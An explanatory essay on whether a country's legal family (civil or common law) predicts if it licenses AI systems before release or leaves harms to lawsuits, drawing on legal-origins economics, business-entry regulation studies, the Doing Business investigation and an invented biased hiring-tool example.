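# Do civil-law countries license AI while common-law countries leave it to the courts?

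## Legal families, licences and lawsuits

Common law and civil law are the two largest families of national legal systems. Common law developed in England, where judges' past decisions became a source of law. Civil law descends from Roman law and rests on national codes, which are long statutes that set out the rules of contract, property and much else in an ordered text. "Civil law" here means this legal family, not the law of private disputes as opposed to crimes. Civil law is older and more widespread. Most of Europe and Latin America uses it, as do parts of Asia and Africa and a few places inside common-law countries, such as Louisiana and Quebec.

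Since the late 1990s, a group of economists has argued that a country's legal family explains much of how its government treats business. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) summed up a decade of that work in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, reporting heavier regulation and more state ownership in civil-law countries, especially those whose law comes from France, than in common-law ones. Artificial intelligence looks like a natural test of this argument. If the pattern holds, France and Brazil should require companies to show that an AI system meets the rules before they sell it, while the United States and India should allow the sale and leave injured people to sue.

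### Codes, precedents and judges

A civil-law judge starts a new case from the general rules in the code, while a common-law judge draws a rule from earlier cases. *A Primer on the Civil-Law System* (Apple and Deyling, 1995) traces the civil-law approach to Rome, where the parties to a lawsuit picked a layman to try that one case. Nobody had reason to treat his ruling as a guide to the next case, and in the sixth century the emperor Justinian made it a principle that judges should decide by laws, not by examples. Scholars developed the law, and civil-law judges still look to professors for authoritative views in a way that few common-law judges do.

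The careers differ as well. In a typical civil-law country a graduate enters the judiciary straight from law school, by examination, and rises through it as a civil servant. Common-law judges usually reach a particular post through a political process, and Apple and Deyling describe no ladder of promotion above it. (That picture fits the United States better than modern England.)

Procedure may matter more than either of these to someone harmed by software. American lawyers can make the other side hand over documents before trial (discovery), and a jury may then decide the case. Civil-law courts have no formal counterpart to discovery and no tradition of juries in private disputes. A case there proceeds through a series of hearings and written submissions, and the judge decides what evidence to admit and usually questions the witnesses. If the proof is in a developer's test records, a claimant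 in such a court depends heavily on how thoroughly the judge is willing to investigate.

Civil-law and common-law countries differ less in practice than the textbook contrast suggests. The French civil code covers injuries to other people only in the most general terms, so French judges have made most of that law themselves, much as English judges did. This is a reason for caution about inferring that a country with a civil code doesn't have lawsuits. Common-law countries also have plenty of statutes, though La Porta and colleagues argue that legislators there often leave the wording loose and expect courts to fill in the details.

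### Conquest, colonies and copying

Scholars disagree about when English and French law diverged. In *Legal Origins*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2002) date the split to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and attribute it to coercion. A litigant can bribe or threaten whoever decides the case, and the greater that danger, the more the decider needs the state's protection. England was fairly peaceful and could rely on independent juries, while France was less peaceful and relied on judges employed by the state, even though this made justice more political.

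Another account gives more weight to the revolutions. English judges were on the winning side in 1688, and a statute of 1701 gave them posts for life. Many French judges had bought their offices from the king and were on the losing side after 1789. The revolutionaries, and then Napoleon, tried to strip judges of any power to make law. La Porta and colleagues don't choose between the two histories, since both lead them to expect the English legal tradition to have more independent courts and more protection for private property.

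Both systems then spread to other countries. Napoleon's armies took his codes to Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and parts of Germany, and France later extended its law to colonies in Africa and Indochina. The British took the common law to North America, Australia, India and South Africa. Other governments adopted foreign law voluntarily. Japan chose the German system, and the new republics of Latin America modelled their codes on the French one, partly because their military leaders admired Napoleon.

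Statisticians can more easily trace later differences between countries to the law itself if an invader imposed the law. When a country chooses its own laws, the reasons for the choice are hard to separate from the effects of the laws.

La Porta and colleagues coded 150 countries by the origin of their commercial law: 42 English, 84 French, 19 German and 5 Scandinavian. The last three groups are branches of civil law, which makes 108 civil-law countries. The researchers put formerly communist states, which earlier papers had often placed in a socialist family, in the French or German group according to the main influence on their new commercial laws. Every country has the same weight in the statistics, so the few where companies build the most advanced AI count no more than the rest. Because the German and Scandinavian groups are small, most of the published comparisons compare English origin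 with French.

### A hypothesis in two halves

La Porta and colleagues argue that legal differences from medieval or Napoleonic times still matter because of what conquerors and colonists passed on. Besides statutes, they brought courts, legal training and ideas about what a government should do when something goes wrong, and each generation of lawyers taught these to the next. On this account, officials facing a new problem lean towards mandates and direct state control in civil-law countries, and towards litigation and rules that support private bargaining in common-law countries. One of their examples is the financial crisis of the 1920s and 1930s. The Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Swedish governments replaced their stock markets with state-controlled allocation of capital, whereas Britain, Canada and the United States eventually strengthened shareholders' rights.

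Carried over to AI, this gives a hypothesis with two halves:

- Civil-law countries demand more before a company releases an AI system.
- Common-law countries rely more on liability after a system has done harm.

A government can leave AI companies alone even where hardly anyone harmed by software could win in court. We therefore can't infer anything about a country's lawsuits from its lack of AI licences, and claims about licensing and claims about lawsuits each need their own evidence.

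The hypothesis also adapts the economists' theory to AI. That theory predates modern AI and concerns state ownership of banks and newspapers as much as rules for products. La Porta and colleagues grant that "all countries mix the two approaches", so it would take a pattern across many countries, rather than a single counter-example, to seriously weaken the hypothesis.

In *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?*, Bradford, Chang and colleagues (2021) found that countries from the same legal family tended to have similar property law, but that family predicted little about antitrust law, the rules against monopolies and cartels. Antitrust is a more recent field than property law, and AI law is newer still, so family may predict little there too. However, La Porta and colleagues point out that labour and securities laws were also created in the twentieth century and still took different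 forms in different families. The antitrust result also concerns how similar countries' laws are, and doesn't by itself show which countries are stricter. Still, it seems reason enough to check the AI hypothesis before relying on it.

*Ex ante* control requires a company to meet a legal demand before it sells a product or begins an activity. *Ex post* liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Writers on AI use the second term more loosely. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, contrasts an ex ante European Union with an ex post United States, but "ex post" there means federal agencies reacting at their own discretion once a problem has appeared. It doesn't include private lawsuits, and the method could hardly have detected them. Nizza ran word counts and related analyses on the EU's AI Act and on four executive orders that President Trump issued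 in 2025, one of them about permits for data centres. A statute on product rules will use words like "conformity" far more often than an order about building permits, whichever country's lawyers draft them.

### One faulty hiring tool

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company builds software that ranks job applicants and trains it on ten years of one employer's decisions. The software marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them women who had children. The company starts selling it in March. In June, an employer relying on it turns down Ana, an accountant who would otherwise have got the job. The problem is realistic enough. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) list prejudice in the training data among the sources of bias in such systems, and note that Illinois already has a law on discriminatory AI in hiring.

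Under a licensing regime, the problem might be caught before March, because the company must submit the tool to a public authority and can't sell it until the authority approves it. If the examiners test for the effect of employment gaps, the tool is never used on Ana. But if they don't think to test for that, the licence does nothing for her, and companies with good tools have also had to wait for approval.

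Self-certification also happens before March, but the company itself tests the product against the legal requirements. It then declares that the product passes and starts selling. Outsiders may never look at those tests unless something goes wrong.

A negligence suit can begin only after June. Ana has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by showing that any competent developer would have looked for this pattern. She'll probably need the company's records to prove it.

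Strict liability removes the argument about care. Ana still has to show, say, that the tool was defective and that the defect cost her the job, but it no longer matters how conscientious the developers were. She could lose on other grounds. A strict-liability statute that covers only bodily injury and damaged property gives nothing to someone who lost a salary. (In practice she might well sue under discrimination law, which has its own rules of proof in many countries.)

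A regulator's fine comes even later, perhaps after a year or two, when there are enough complaints to reveal the pattern. The company pays the fine to the state, not to Ana, and the regulator may also order it to repair or withdraw the tool.

The distinction between acting before harm and acting after it is less sharp than this timetable suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein count licensing and testing as preventive, but they place tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongs, on both sides, because the company pays after the harm but the prospect of paying gives it a reason to test in February. They also consider who bears the cost first. Developers pay for compliance before release and usually pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, the victim bears the loss until a court shifts it, and a lawsuit may be slow, expensive or unsuccessful.

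### Scoring control and liability

Comparing countries requires finer distinctions than ex ante and ex post. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules in the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, treats whether intervention is ex ante or ex post as one of several metrics, which also include enforcement and the range of sectors covered. It classifies one AI instrument from each jurisdiction, so it does not cover the ordinary law of negligence. The claim that common-law countries leave AI to the courts is largely about that law.

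The comparison here therefore uses two home-made measures, which come from no published index. Ex ante control gets a score from 0 to 4.

| Score | Demand | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI-specific demand | Only general law, such as employment and privacy law, applies |
| 1 | Duties that officials enforce only after a breach | The company must not sell a discriminatory tool, but nobody checks in advance |
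| 2 | Disclosure or registration before release | The company publishes or files a description, then sells |
| 3 | Self-certification before release | The company tests the tool against the rules and declares that it passes |
| 4 | Outside or government approval before release | An independent body or a public authority must approve the tool first |

The numbers only give an order, so a 4 isn't twice a 2. A regulator's fine in Ana's case would be a 1, because the duty exists before release but officials enforce it only afterwards. Much of what Nizza calls ex post would also be a 1. Each score should apply to a particular kind of system, since a government might require approval for AI in surgery and demand nothing of a chatbot. The scale covers the law as written, not how officials apply it, and an official who approves everything may restrain companies less than one who audits their self-certifications.

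Liability won't fit on a single line, because a rule can be generous in one respect and mean in another. Four questions describe it:

1. Who may sue? It might be Ana alone, everyone whom employers turned down because of the tool, or an association acting for them.
2. Must the claimant prove fault? Under negligence she must, and under strict liability she need not.
3. Who must produce the evidence? Ana's lawyers may be able to demand the company's files, or a judge may control access to them. A legislature can also make the company prove that its tool worked properly.
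4. What can the claimant recover? Possibilities include lost pay, a sum for distress, punitive damages, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

The answers interact. Strict liability with no access to the developer's records could leave Ana worse off than negligence with full discovery.

A country can rank high on both measures, because an official decides whether the tool may go on sale and a court decides later whether Ana gets compensation. She can sue over a licensed tool unless the legislature makes approval a defence. Licensing may even help her, because the company has had to produce test records and a missed requirement is useful evidence of carelessness. A legislature could instead have tools examined in advance and then shield approved companies from suits. The two-part hypothesis implies a similar trade-off across the world's legal families,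 with strict control and weaker liability in civil-law countries and the reverse in common-law ones. A civil-law country with strict controls and generous courts would fit the first half of the hypothesis and count against the second.

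## Rules for starting a business in 85 countries

Much of the evidence that civil-law countries demand more in advance comes from counting the paperwork needed to start a business. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) records what an entrepreneur in each of 85 countries had to do in 1999 before a new company could legally open, how long this took, and what it cost in official fees. The World Bank later repeated the exercise every year for a much larger group of countries, creating a record of how the rules changed.

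### An invented company

Most countries have different rules for bakeries, banks and chemical plants, so the researchers compared the rules for one imaginary company that was the same everywhere. It does general industrial or commercial business in the country's largest city. Its owners are citizens with limited liability for its debts. They put in cash worth ten times the country's annual income per head, or the legal minimum if that is higher. The company rents its premises and doesn't trade abroad, and a month after opening it has between 5 and 50 employees. It sells nothing that carries a special tax, such as alcohol or tobacco. It is also exempt from all requirements specific to its industry, including environmental ones, so the study would not count a licence required only for AI companies.

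The researchers read official publications and development agencies' reports to find out what each government required of such a company, then checked the details with the relevant government offices. They also commissioned at least one independent report per country from a local law firm. Where official estimates of time or cost disagreed, they took the median.

The researchers counted a step as a "procedure" only if the law required the founders to deal with someone outside the company, such as a government office, a notary, an auditor or a maker of company seals. A shareholders' meeting to adopt the company's bylaws didn't count, because it involved no outsiders. Hiring a lawyer to draft those bylaws counted only if the law required a lawyer. The researchers left out anything that could wait until the company was open. If getting one document meant dealing with two offices, they counted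 two procedures. For example, a Bulgarian founder collected a registration certificate in Sofia and paid the fee for it at a designated bank, which counted as two procedures.

The figures describe the official route, assuming that every office works efficiently and nobody asks for a bribe. In Georgia, that route took 13 procedures, 69 business days and $375. A Georgian could instead pay a legal advisory firm $610 and have a company in three business days. Djankov and colleagues used the figures for the official route because they wanted to compare official rules, so a high number of procedures doesn't necessarily mean that many people went through all of them.

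### From 2 procedures to 21

Canada and Australia each required two procedures, which took two days. The Dominican Republic required 21, which took 80 business days and cost more than four and a half times annual income per person. The average country required about 10 procedures and 47 business days, with fees equal to 47 percent of annual income per person.

Starting a business in New Zealand took three procedures and three days. Founders asked for approval of the company's name on the registrar's website, then applied online to the registrar and to the tax authorities.

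Starting a business in France took 15 procedures and 53 business days. Founders had to check the name with the national institute for industrial property and get either the mayor's permission to use a home as an office or a notarised lease. They collected proof of a clean criminal record and a certificate of marital status from separate authorities. They deposited the start-up capital, which stayed frozen until they had proof of registration. They had the articles of association notarised, published a notice in an approved journal, took four copies of the articles to the local tax office and applied for registration. Before opening, they still had to inform the post office, guarantee the payment of taxes, unfreeze the capital, have an official initial the company's ledgers and file for social security. According to a French business magazine quoted in the study, something was always missing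 from the file, and most founders ended up using a lawyer.

Very few of the procedures concerned safety. The researchers sorted them by purpose and found that the average country had about six for general screening of the company and its founders, two for tax and two for labour, but only 0.34 for health and safety and 0.14 for the environment. The list of common requirements includes joining a chamber of commerce and getting a permit to play music in public, and some governments required the music permit for every type of business.

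### Twice as many steps

Poor countries tended to require more procedures than rich ones. The richest quarter of the sample averaged 6.8, against 11.8 for the rest. A comparison of legal families therefore has to allow for income, or it might only show that one family contains more poor countries. The researchers did this with a regression, a statistical method for estimating the separate contribution of each factor. They worked with the natural logarithm of the number of procedures, so that the results describe proportional differences. Their equation is:

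log of procedures = 2.9492 − 0.1434 × log of income per head + a number for the legal family

Countries of French or German legal origin had about 2.1 times as many procedures for starting a business as common-law countries with the same income. Countries of socialist origin (the communist and formerly communist states, which had their own group in 2002) had about 1.6 times as many, and Scandinavian countries had practically the same number. These multiples come from raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each group's coefficient, which is 0.72 for French origin, 0.73 for German, 0.49 for socialist and −0.01 for Scandinavian. The coefficient for common-law countries is zero because they are the baseline.

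Based on the standard error that Djankov and colleagues report, the French multiple is probably between 1.7 and 2.5. The Scandinavian multiple could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4, because the sample includes only four Scandinavian countries. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference as large as a doubling.

To apply the equation to Britain, we start with its income per head of $22,640, which has a natural logarithm of about 10.03. Multiplying by 0.1434 gives 1.44, and subtracting this from 2.9492 leaves 1.51. Since e to the power of 1.51 is about 4.5, the equation predicts between four and five procedures, and Britain had five.

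France's income was almost the same, at $23,480, so the income part is again 1.44. Adding the French number gives 2.9492 + 0.7245 − 1.44, or 2.23, which corresponds to about 9.3 procedures. France had 15, nearly six more than the estimate based on its legal family and income.

The same arithmetic for a few more countries shows how much the families overlap:

| Country | Legal origin | Income per head, 1999 | Expected procedures | Actual procedures |
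|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Scandinavian | $32,030 | 4.3 | 3 |
| United States | English | $30,600 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Britain | English | $22,640 | 4.5 | 5 |
| India | English | $450 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Kenya | English | $360 | 8.2 | 11 |
| Germany | German | $25,350 | 9.2 | 10 |
| France | French | $23,480 | 9.3 | 15 |

India and Kenya have common law and Germany has civil law, but India had as many procedures as Germany, and Kenya had one more. Income explains part of this. According to the equation, a country twice as rich has about 10 percent fewer procedures, and Germany was more than fifty times as rich as India. Denmark, a civil-law country, also had fewer procedures than the United States, a common-law country.

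Rich countries with the same legal origin also vary a lot. Belgium and the Netherlands, both in the French group, had 8 procedures each, about half as many as France or Italy, which had 16.

Legal family and income together account for 63 percent of the variation in the (logged) number of procedures. Six measures of a country's politics, such as how free it was and how tightly its constitution limited the executive, each accounted for between 24 and 34 percent when combined with income. Legal origin therefore explains the number of procedures very well by the standards of research that compares countries. English origin is associated with clearly fewer procedures and less time, but its correlation with official fees is weak and statistically insignificant.

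### Who benefits from the paperwork

Djankov and colleagues mainly wanted to know why governments screen new companies, rather than how legal families differ. Screening may protect the public from shoddy goods and unreliable sellers, or it may protect established companies from competition. A third possibility, which they call the tollbooth view, is that officials create permits so that they can collect bribes for granting them.

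The researchers found no evidence that screening protected the public by improving products or reducing pollution. In countries that required more procedures, fewer companies held international quality certificates, water pollution was no lower and deaths from accidental poisoning were no rarer. Corruption was also much worse. With income held constant, requiring ten fewer procedures was associated with a drop in corruption of 0.8 of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between Italy and France. Democratic governments with limited powers required fewer procedures than autocratic ones. The researchers concluded that the tollbooth view fitted the evidence best.

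The study shows that a large amount of general screening brought no visible benefit to the public, but this isn't evidence that checking AI systems before release is useless or corrupt. The result isn't surprising, because the screening included requirements such as a certificate of marital status, which was unlikely to prevent poisonings. The study also draws more cautious conclusions about legal families than about autocracy, noting that French-law countries might be readier to deal with market failures. In that case, the extra steps would reflect a different view of what government is for, not a greater appetite for bribes.

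### Labour rules, conscription and bounced cheques

In their 2008 summary, La Porta and colleagues reran the entry regression on the same number of countries, but without a separate socialist group. The French coefficient barely changed, at 0.69, which still means twice as many procedures as in a comparable common-law country. The German coefficient fell to 0.52, or about 1.7 times as many, probably because the researchers had moved countries such as Hungary and the Czech Republic into the German group, and these had fewer procedures than most formerly communist states.

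They compare this result with others from the same research programme. The table below gives the estimated difference from common-law countries, again with income held constant. A plus sign means more of the thing measured.

| What the researchers measured | Countries | Range of the measure | French | German | Scandinavian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to open a business (log) | 85 | 0.69 to 3.0 | +0.69 | +0.52 | −0.19 |
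| Strictness of labour rules | 84 | 0.15 to 0.83 | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| Military conscription | 146 | 0 to 1 | +0.55 | +0.83 | +0.72 |
| Formalism of court procedure | 109 | 0.73 to 6.0 | +1.49 | +0.99 | +0.76 |
| Disclosure to buyers of new shares | 49 | 0 to 1 | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

Every number here is statistically distinguishable from zero except the Scandinavian one for opening a business. La Porta and colleagues think the breadth of the results matters most. A sceptic can find fault with the count of procedures, but would then need separate objections to the results on labour law and the army.

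"Formalism" is a measure of how elaborate a court's procedure is for a simple case, here the collection of a bounced cheque. Civil-law countries have the more formal courts, and cheques take longer to collect where procedure is more formal. (One sentence in the 2008 paper has this the wrong way round, attributing the greater formalism to common-law countries. The paper's own table and the rest of its argument show that this is a slip.)

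Starting a company was about as easy in Scandinavian countries as in common-law ones, but Scandinavian labour rules were the strictest of any legal family. A government can regulate one business activity lightly and another strictly, which makes it hard to rank countries by a general taste for regulation.

Share offerings are a bigger difficulty. Before selling new shares to the public, a company usually has to publish a prospectus, a document describing the business and its risks. Common-law countries require more disclosure than any of the civil-law groups. La Porta and colleagues also report other researchers' finding that common-law countries give their securities regulators bigger budgets and more staff.

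La Porta and colleagues don't regard this as a contradiction, since they expect common-law rules to support markets, and a prospectus does so by helping buyers judge what they are buying. That may be right, but it means their theory doesn't correspond neatly to the distinction between control before and after the event. A law that made AI companies publish their safety tests before release would score 2 on the scale for ex ante control, above a law that only fined companies after a breach. Yet under their theory it could be typical common-law regulation.

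### Why an old habit might reach a new problem

La Porta and colleagues call their explanation the Legal Origins Theory. It starts from a trade-off between protecting people from one another and protecting them from the state. A government with more power to prevent private harms such as fraud and violence also has more opportunity to harm people itself. According to the theory, French civil law gives relatively more weight to controlling private disorder, and common law to preventing abuse by the state. Institutions and legal training then pass on these priorities, along with a familiar set of tools.

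Conscription shows how a government's habit of relying on officials can reinforce itself. Napoleon could draft soldiers on an enormous scale because France already had officials who could administer the draft in every village. Once a government has such a bureaucracy, giving it another job is fairly easy. A country without one would have to build it first, and may find it easier to let people sue. Similarly, governments with large product-safety agencies might have those agencies regulate AI, and governments with busy courts might leave it to the courts. This explanation still needs to be checked against what governments did.

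According to the theory, lawmakers may apply a familiar tool where it does no good. La Porta and colleagues' own example is the excessive regulation of new businesses in civil-law countries. But they don't believe that a country's legal origin permanently determines its rules. They argue that some features of a legal system are very hard to change, but that a government can cut the number of steps for opening a company without disturbing anything fundamental.

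More importantly for AI, they also concede that they expect every country to turn to the civil-law approach when disorder is severe. They point out that common-law countries use central planning in wartime and increase state control in response to terrorism. If a common-law country began to require government approval for powerful AI models because its leaders feared a catastrophe, this would count against the simple hypothesis that common-law countries leave AI to the courts. It would be much weaker evidence against the underlying theory, which already allows for emergencies. That exception makes the theory difficult to test on AI, since many people regard the technology as dangerous.

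La Porta and colleagues list how legal systems "enter new spheres of regulation" as an open question. They had many historical examples, but wrote that nobody had produced a comprehensive account. So applying their theory to AI uses it in an area where they thought the work was unfinished.

### The gap closes

The original study covered only 1999, and governments have since removed many of the steps it counted. *Some Evidence of Regulatory Convergence* (Djankov, Luksic and Zhang, 2022) uses World Bank data to compare 173 economies in 2005 and 2019. In 2005 the average common-law country required 8.4 procedures to start a business and the average civil-law country 10.7. By 2019 the averages had fallen to 6.5 and 6.7.

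The difference had shrunk from 2.3 procedures to 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.615). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about six times in ten. Countries of French and German legal origin made most of the cuts. After adjusting for income, each group removed about two more procedures than common-law countries did.

The study also covered building permits, tax and property registration. For building permits, the civil-law average was somewhat higher than the common-law one in 2005 and had moved closer to it by 2019, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in either year. Companies in civil-law countries made 36.6 tax payments a year in 2005, against 30.2 in common-law countries, but by 2019 they made fewer, 21.7 against 25.8. Civil-law countries also ended up with slightly fewer steps for registering property,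 5.7 against 6.2. Poor countries cut more than rich ones in some areas, but rich countries still had fewer procedures in all four areas, including starting a business.

Djankov, Luksic and Zhang didn't investigate what caused the changes, and they warn that their evidence is narrow. A country can have light rules for new companies and strict ones for employment or the environment. Labour law seems to be an example. According to research cited by La Porta and colleagues, Britain deregulated its labour market after 1970 while France did the opposite.

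Court procedure has changed even less. La Porta and colleagues describe a study of 20 common-law and 20 civil-law countries from 1950 to 2000. Formalism fell by about a tenth in the average common-law country and rose by about a tenth in the average civil-law one, so the gap between the two groups widened slightly.

This contrast could matter for AI. Rules about what a company must do before releasing a model are mostly new legislation, which politicians can copy from abroad or repeal after an election. A lawsuit over harm from the same model goes through courts whose procedure is decades or centuries old. If company registration and court procedure are any guide, a country's legal family may predict how an injured person's case will proceed better than it predicts whether the model needed approval before release.

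The data stop after 2019 because the World Bank discontinued their source, *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The ranking was controversial from early on, and the French government accused its creators of an Anglo-Saxon bias. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank (2021) paused publication, ordered reviews and audits, and ended the series in September 2021.

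The Bank had also hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that China ranked 85th in the final draft of the 2018 edition. Under pressure from the Bank's senior management, a small group of *Doing Business* managers then changed three of China's indicators, including the one for starting a business. China's published rank was 78th, the same as the year before. The irregularities in the 2020 edition concerned Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

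Simeon Djankov, the lead author of both the 2002 study and the 2022 one, was a founder of *Doing Business*. According to Machen and colleagues, he worked with the managers to find changes that would raise China's score, and approved the result by email. He told the investigators that he did not remember the email. They also reported that in 2019 he told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place on a list of the most improved countries, and that the staff then raised Saudi Arabia's score. Djankov said the push to change the Saudi data came from two other senior officials.

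These events damaged confidence in the whole series, but they probably don't overturn the finding about convergence. Changes to four countries could hardly produce an average fall of four procedures across more than a hundred civil-law ones. The ranking itself may be a bigger problem, because a government that wants a better place has a reason to abolish the steps that the ranking counts and may leave everything else alone. In that case the convergence is real but limited to those steps. Either way, many civil-law governments dropped a supposedly deep-rooted habit within fifteen years once they had a reason to.

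### Company registration is not product approval

The invented hiring tool shows the limits of this evidence. Suppose its developer had set up in France in 1999. The founders would have gone through 15 procedures, including proving that they had no criminal record and telling the post office about their business. No official would have looked at the software. Those 15 procedures would score 0 on the scale for ex ante control, because that scale concerns demands on AI systems.

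It is just as easy to make the opposite error and read a low count of procedures as a sign that a country requires few licences. A country could let anyone register a company in two days and still forbid that company to sell a medical device without a government permit. The count would omit the permit because Djankov and colleagues exempted their hypothetical company from industry-specific requirements. They could hardly have compared 85 countries otherwise, but a licence for AI would be an industry-specific requirement, so the count would omit it too.

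Counting steps would be a poor way to measure an AI licence even without the exemption. Informing the post office and passing a year-long safety review would each count as one procedure, so a government with a single demanding approval process might restrain AI companies far more than a government that requires ten forms. A critique of the World Bank's index on the Oxford Law Blogs makes the related complaint that registration requirements differ in significance and that many depend on context.

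One argument for extending the finding to AI is that the entry rules reflect a general habit of checking things, so a government that makes founders prove their marital status will probably want to check AI too. There is some support for this. Djankov and colleagues found that countries with more entry procedures also tended to have stricter labour rules, and the results on conscription are consistent with the argument. Around the year 2000, civil-law countries seem to have been more inclined than common-law ones to control several quite different activities directly.

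How far that inclination extends to AI depends partly on which existing area of law AI rules resemble. If they resemble labour law, we should expect stricter rules in civil-law countries, including Scandinavian ones. If AI is more like a share offering, where the seller knows much more about the product than the buyer, common-law countries might well have the stricter rules. We can't tell from the economists' data which comparison is better.

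The evidence on lawsuits is even more limited. The entry study does not cover who can sue over an injury, what they have to prove or how much they receive. The closest measure in the 2008 summary is court formalism, which suggests that simple claims move faster in common-law countries.

But a bounced cheque is about as simple as a claim can be, because it shows the debtor's signature and the amount. Ana, the accountant the hiring tool marked down, would have no such document.

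## Other explanations for the difference

Civil-law and common-law countries differ in much besides law. Former British colonies usually inherited British schools and administration along with the common law, and much of continental Europe was invaded and occupied in the twentieth century, while Britain and the United States were not. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern that the economists attribute to legal family. In 2008 La Porta and colleagues replied to three alternative explanations, which were politics, twentieth-century history and culture. Later critics raised others, and a separate group of economists doubts that the choice between regulation and lawsuits depends much on the country.

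### Politics and war

The legal scholar Mark Roe and several economists attribute the difference to electoral politics. La Porta and colleagues combine their arguments as follows. In the middle of the twentieth century, often after hyperinflation, depression or defeat in war, the families that controlled continental Europe's big companies allied with organised workers, won elections and wrote rules that benefited both groups. The families kept control because outside shareholders had few rights, the workers got secure jobs, and both gained from rules that made it hard to start a competing business. The United States had no such alliance. On this account, French or German legal origin would only indicate where such an alliance came to power.

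La Porta and colleagues doubt that unions would have made this bargain. Weak shareholder rights let controlling families divert company money to themselves, and workers would presumably rather tax that money or share it. They also added political measures to their regressions. If politics were the cause, the gap between French-law and common-law countries should mostly vanish among countries with similar politics, but the gap in the number of steps needed to open a business did not.

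| Held constant, besides income | Countries | Steps in French-law countries, as a multiple of common-law ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85 | 2.0 |
| Years of left or centre government, 1928–95 | 86 | 2.0 |
| Share of workers in unions | 71 | 2.0 |
| Proportional representation (democracies only) | 38 | 2.4 |
| Nothing else (autocracies only) | 47 | 1.6 |

Politics did matter for some other rules. Countries with more years of left or centre government had stricter labour laws and more state-owned banks, though the French difference remained large in both.

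La Porta and colleagues rely most on the autocracies. A dictator's laws presumably don't reflect what a democratic majority wanted, yet French-law autocracies still required about 1.6 times as many steps as common-law ones. This is good evidence against elections as the explanation, but weaker evidence that law is the cause, because a colonial administration could have had the same effect in a country that never held a free vote. German-law autocracies also required hardly more steps than common-law ones.

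Roe argues more specifically that the Second World War caused more destruction in civil-law countries, which radicalised their politics and led to laws that favoured workers over investors. In a sample of 24 mostly rich countries, those whose economies did worst between 1913 and 1945 later had fewer companies with widely spread ownership. La Porta and colleagues found no such relationship in 34 countries, but they had to use a different measure of ownership to get the larger sample, and many of the added countries were poor and had stayed out of the war. Roe's argument could still be right for western Europe, where most of the civil-law countries with detailed AI rules are.

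Another historical objection is that the gap in stock market size between legal families reversed during the twentieth century. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that in 1913 the stock market was worth 66 percent of national income in the average French-law country and 53 percent in the average common-law one. By 1999 the French-law average was 74 percent and the common-law average was 130 percent. Legal families hardly changed in between, so they can't explain the reversal on their own.

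La Porta and colleagues checked the sources and found that the French average depended heavily on Cuba, whose ratio was 219 percent. Most of that was bonds. Cuba's ratio was 33 percent for shares alone, and the largest company listed there was an electricity firm incorporated in New Jersey. Correcting Cuba's figure lowers the French average to 47 percent, below the common-law average. They admit that they picked Cuba because its figure looked bizarre, and that a full check would find errors in both directions. They also accept that the gap widened greatly during the century. They argue that this happened because state-led finance worked tolerably well during wars and depressions, while rules supporting markets worked better in the calmer decades afterwards.

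That may be true, but legal family would then be only part of the cause. The gap between the families in stock markets grew over the twentieth century, and their gap in company registration closed in the early twenty-first. Every country stayed in the same legal family throughout, so something else must determine when the families differ.

### Accountable politicians

One possible explanation is how easily a country can hold its politicians to account. In *When Does Legal Origin Matter?* (2008), Amin and Ranjan compared 33 common-law and 59 French-law countries, using World Bank counts of the procedures for starting a business between 2003 and 2007. They split the countries by a standard index of the limits on a government's power, averaged over the 1980s so that recent business reforms couldn't have influenced it.

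| Limits on the government | Civil-law average | Common-law average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 11.2 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Weak | 11.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |

Civil-law countries required about eleven procedures whether the limits on their governments were strong or weak, while common-law countries with strong limits required about three fewer than those with weak ones. In a regression, the effect of common law was indistinguishable from zero where the index showed the weakest limits on government. Where it showed the strongest, common-law countries had roughly half as many procedures as civil-law ones.

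Amin and Ranjan build on the tollbooth view. They argue that independent courts make it harder for politicians to profit from permits, but that a politician whom nobody can remove will find a way around the courts, so courts make a difference only where other checks on politicians also work. The statistics can't confirm that mechanism, but La Porta and colleagues' figures fit it, because their French multiple was also larger among democracies than among autocracies.

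If the same holds for AI, legal family should make a difference between democracies such as France and Britain, but almost none between autocracies. Amin and Ranjan caution that their result may not extend to rules on contracts or investor protection, because politicians have less to gain from those than from business permits. They also left out countries of German, Scandinavian and socialist legal origin, so their result doesn't cover Germany, Japan or China.

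### Colonial rulers

Outside Europe, most countries got their legal family from the power that colonised them. The same power also ran the schools, collected the taxes and decided who could own land. *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) points out that where countries had no say in their legal origin, it coincides almost perfectly with these other colonial policies. This makes it hard to separate the effects of law from those of the other policies in the cases the economists value, where the colony didn't choose its law.

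Education is another possible explanation. La Porta and colleagues report that between 1960 and 2000, income per head grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly in French-law countries than in common-law ones. The difference weakens once they account for years of schooling in 1960, which were much higher in common-law countries even at the same income. Other researchers have suggested that Britain adapted colonial schools to local conditions and taught in local languages, while France sent French teachers and textbooks. If so, colonial education policy may explain some of the growth difference that seems to come from legal systems.

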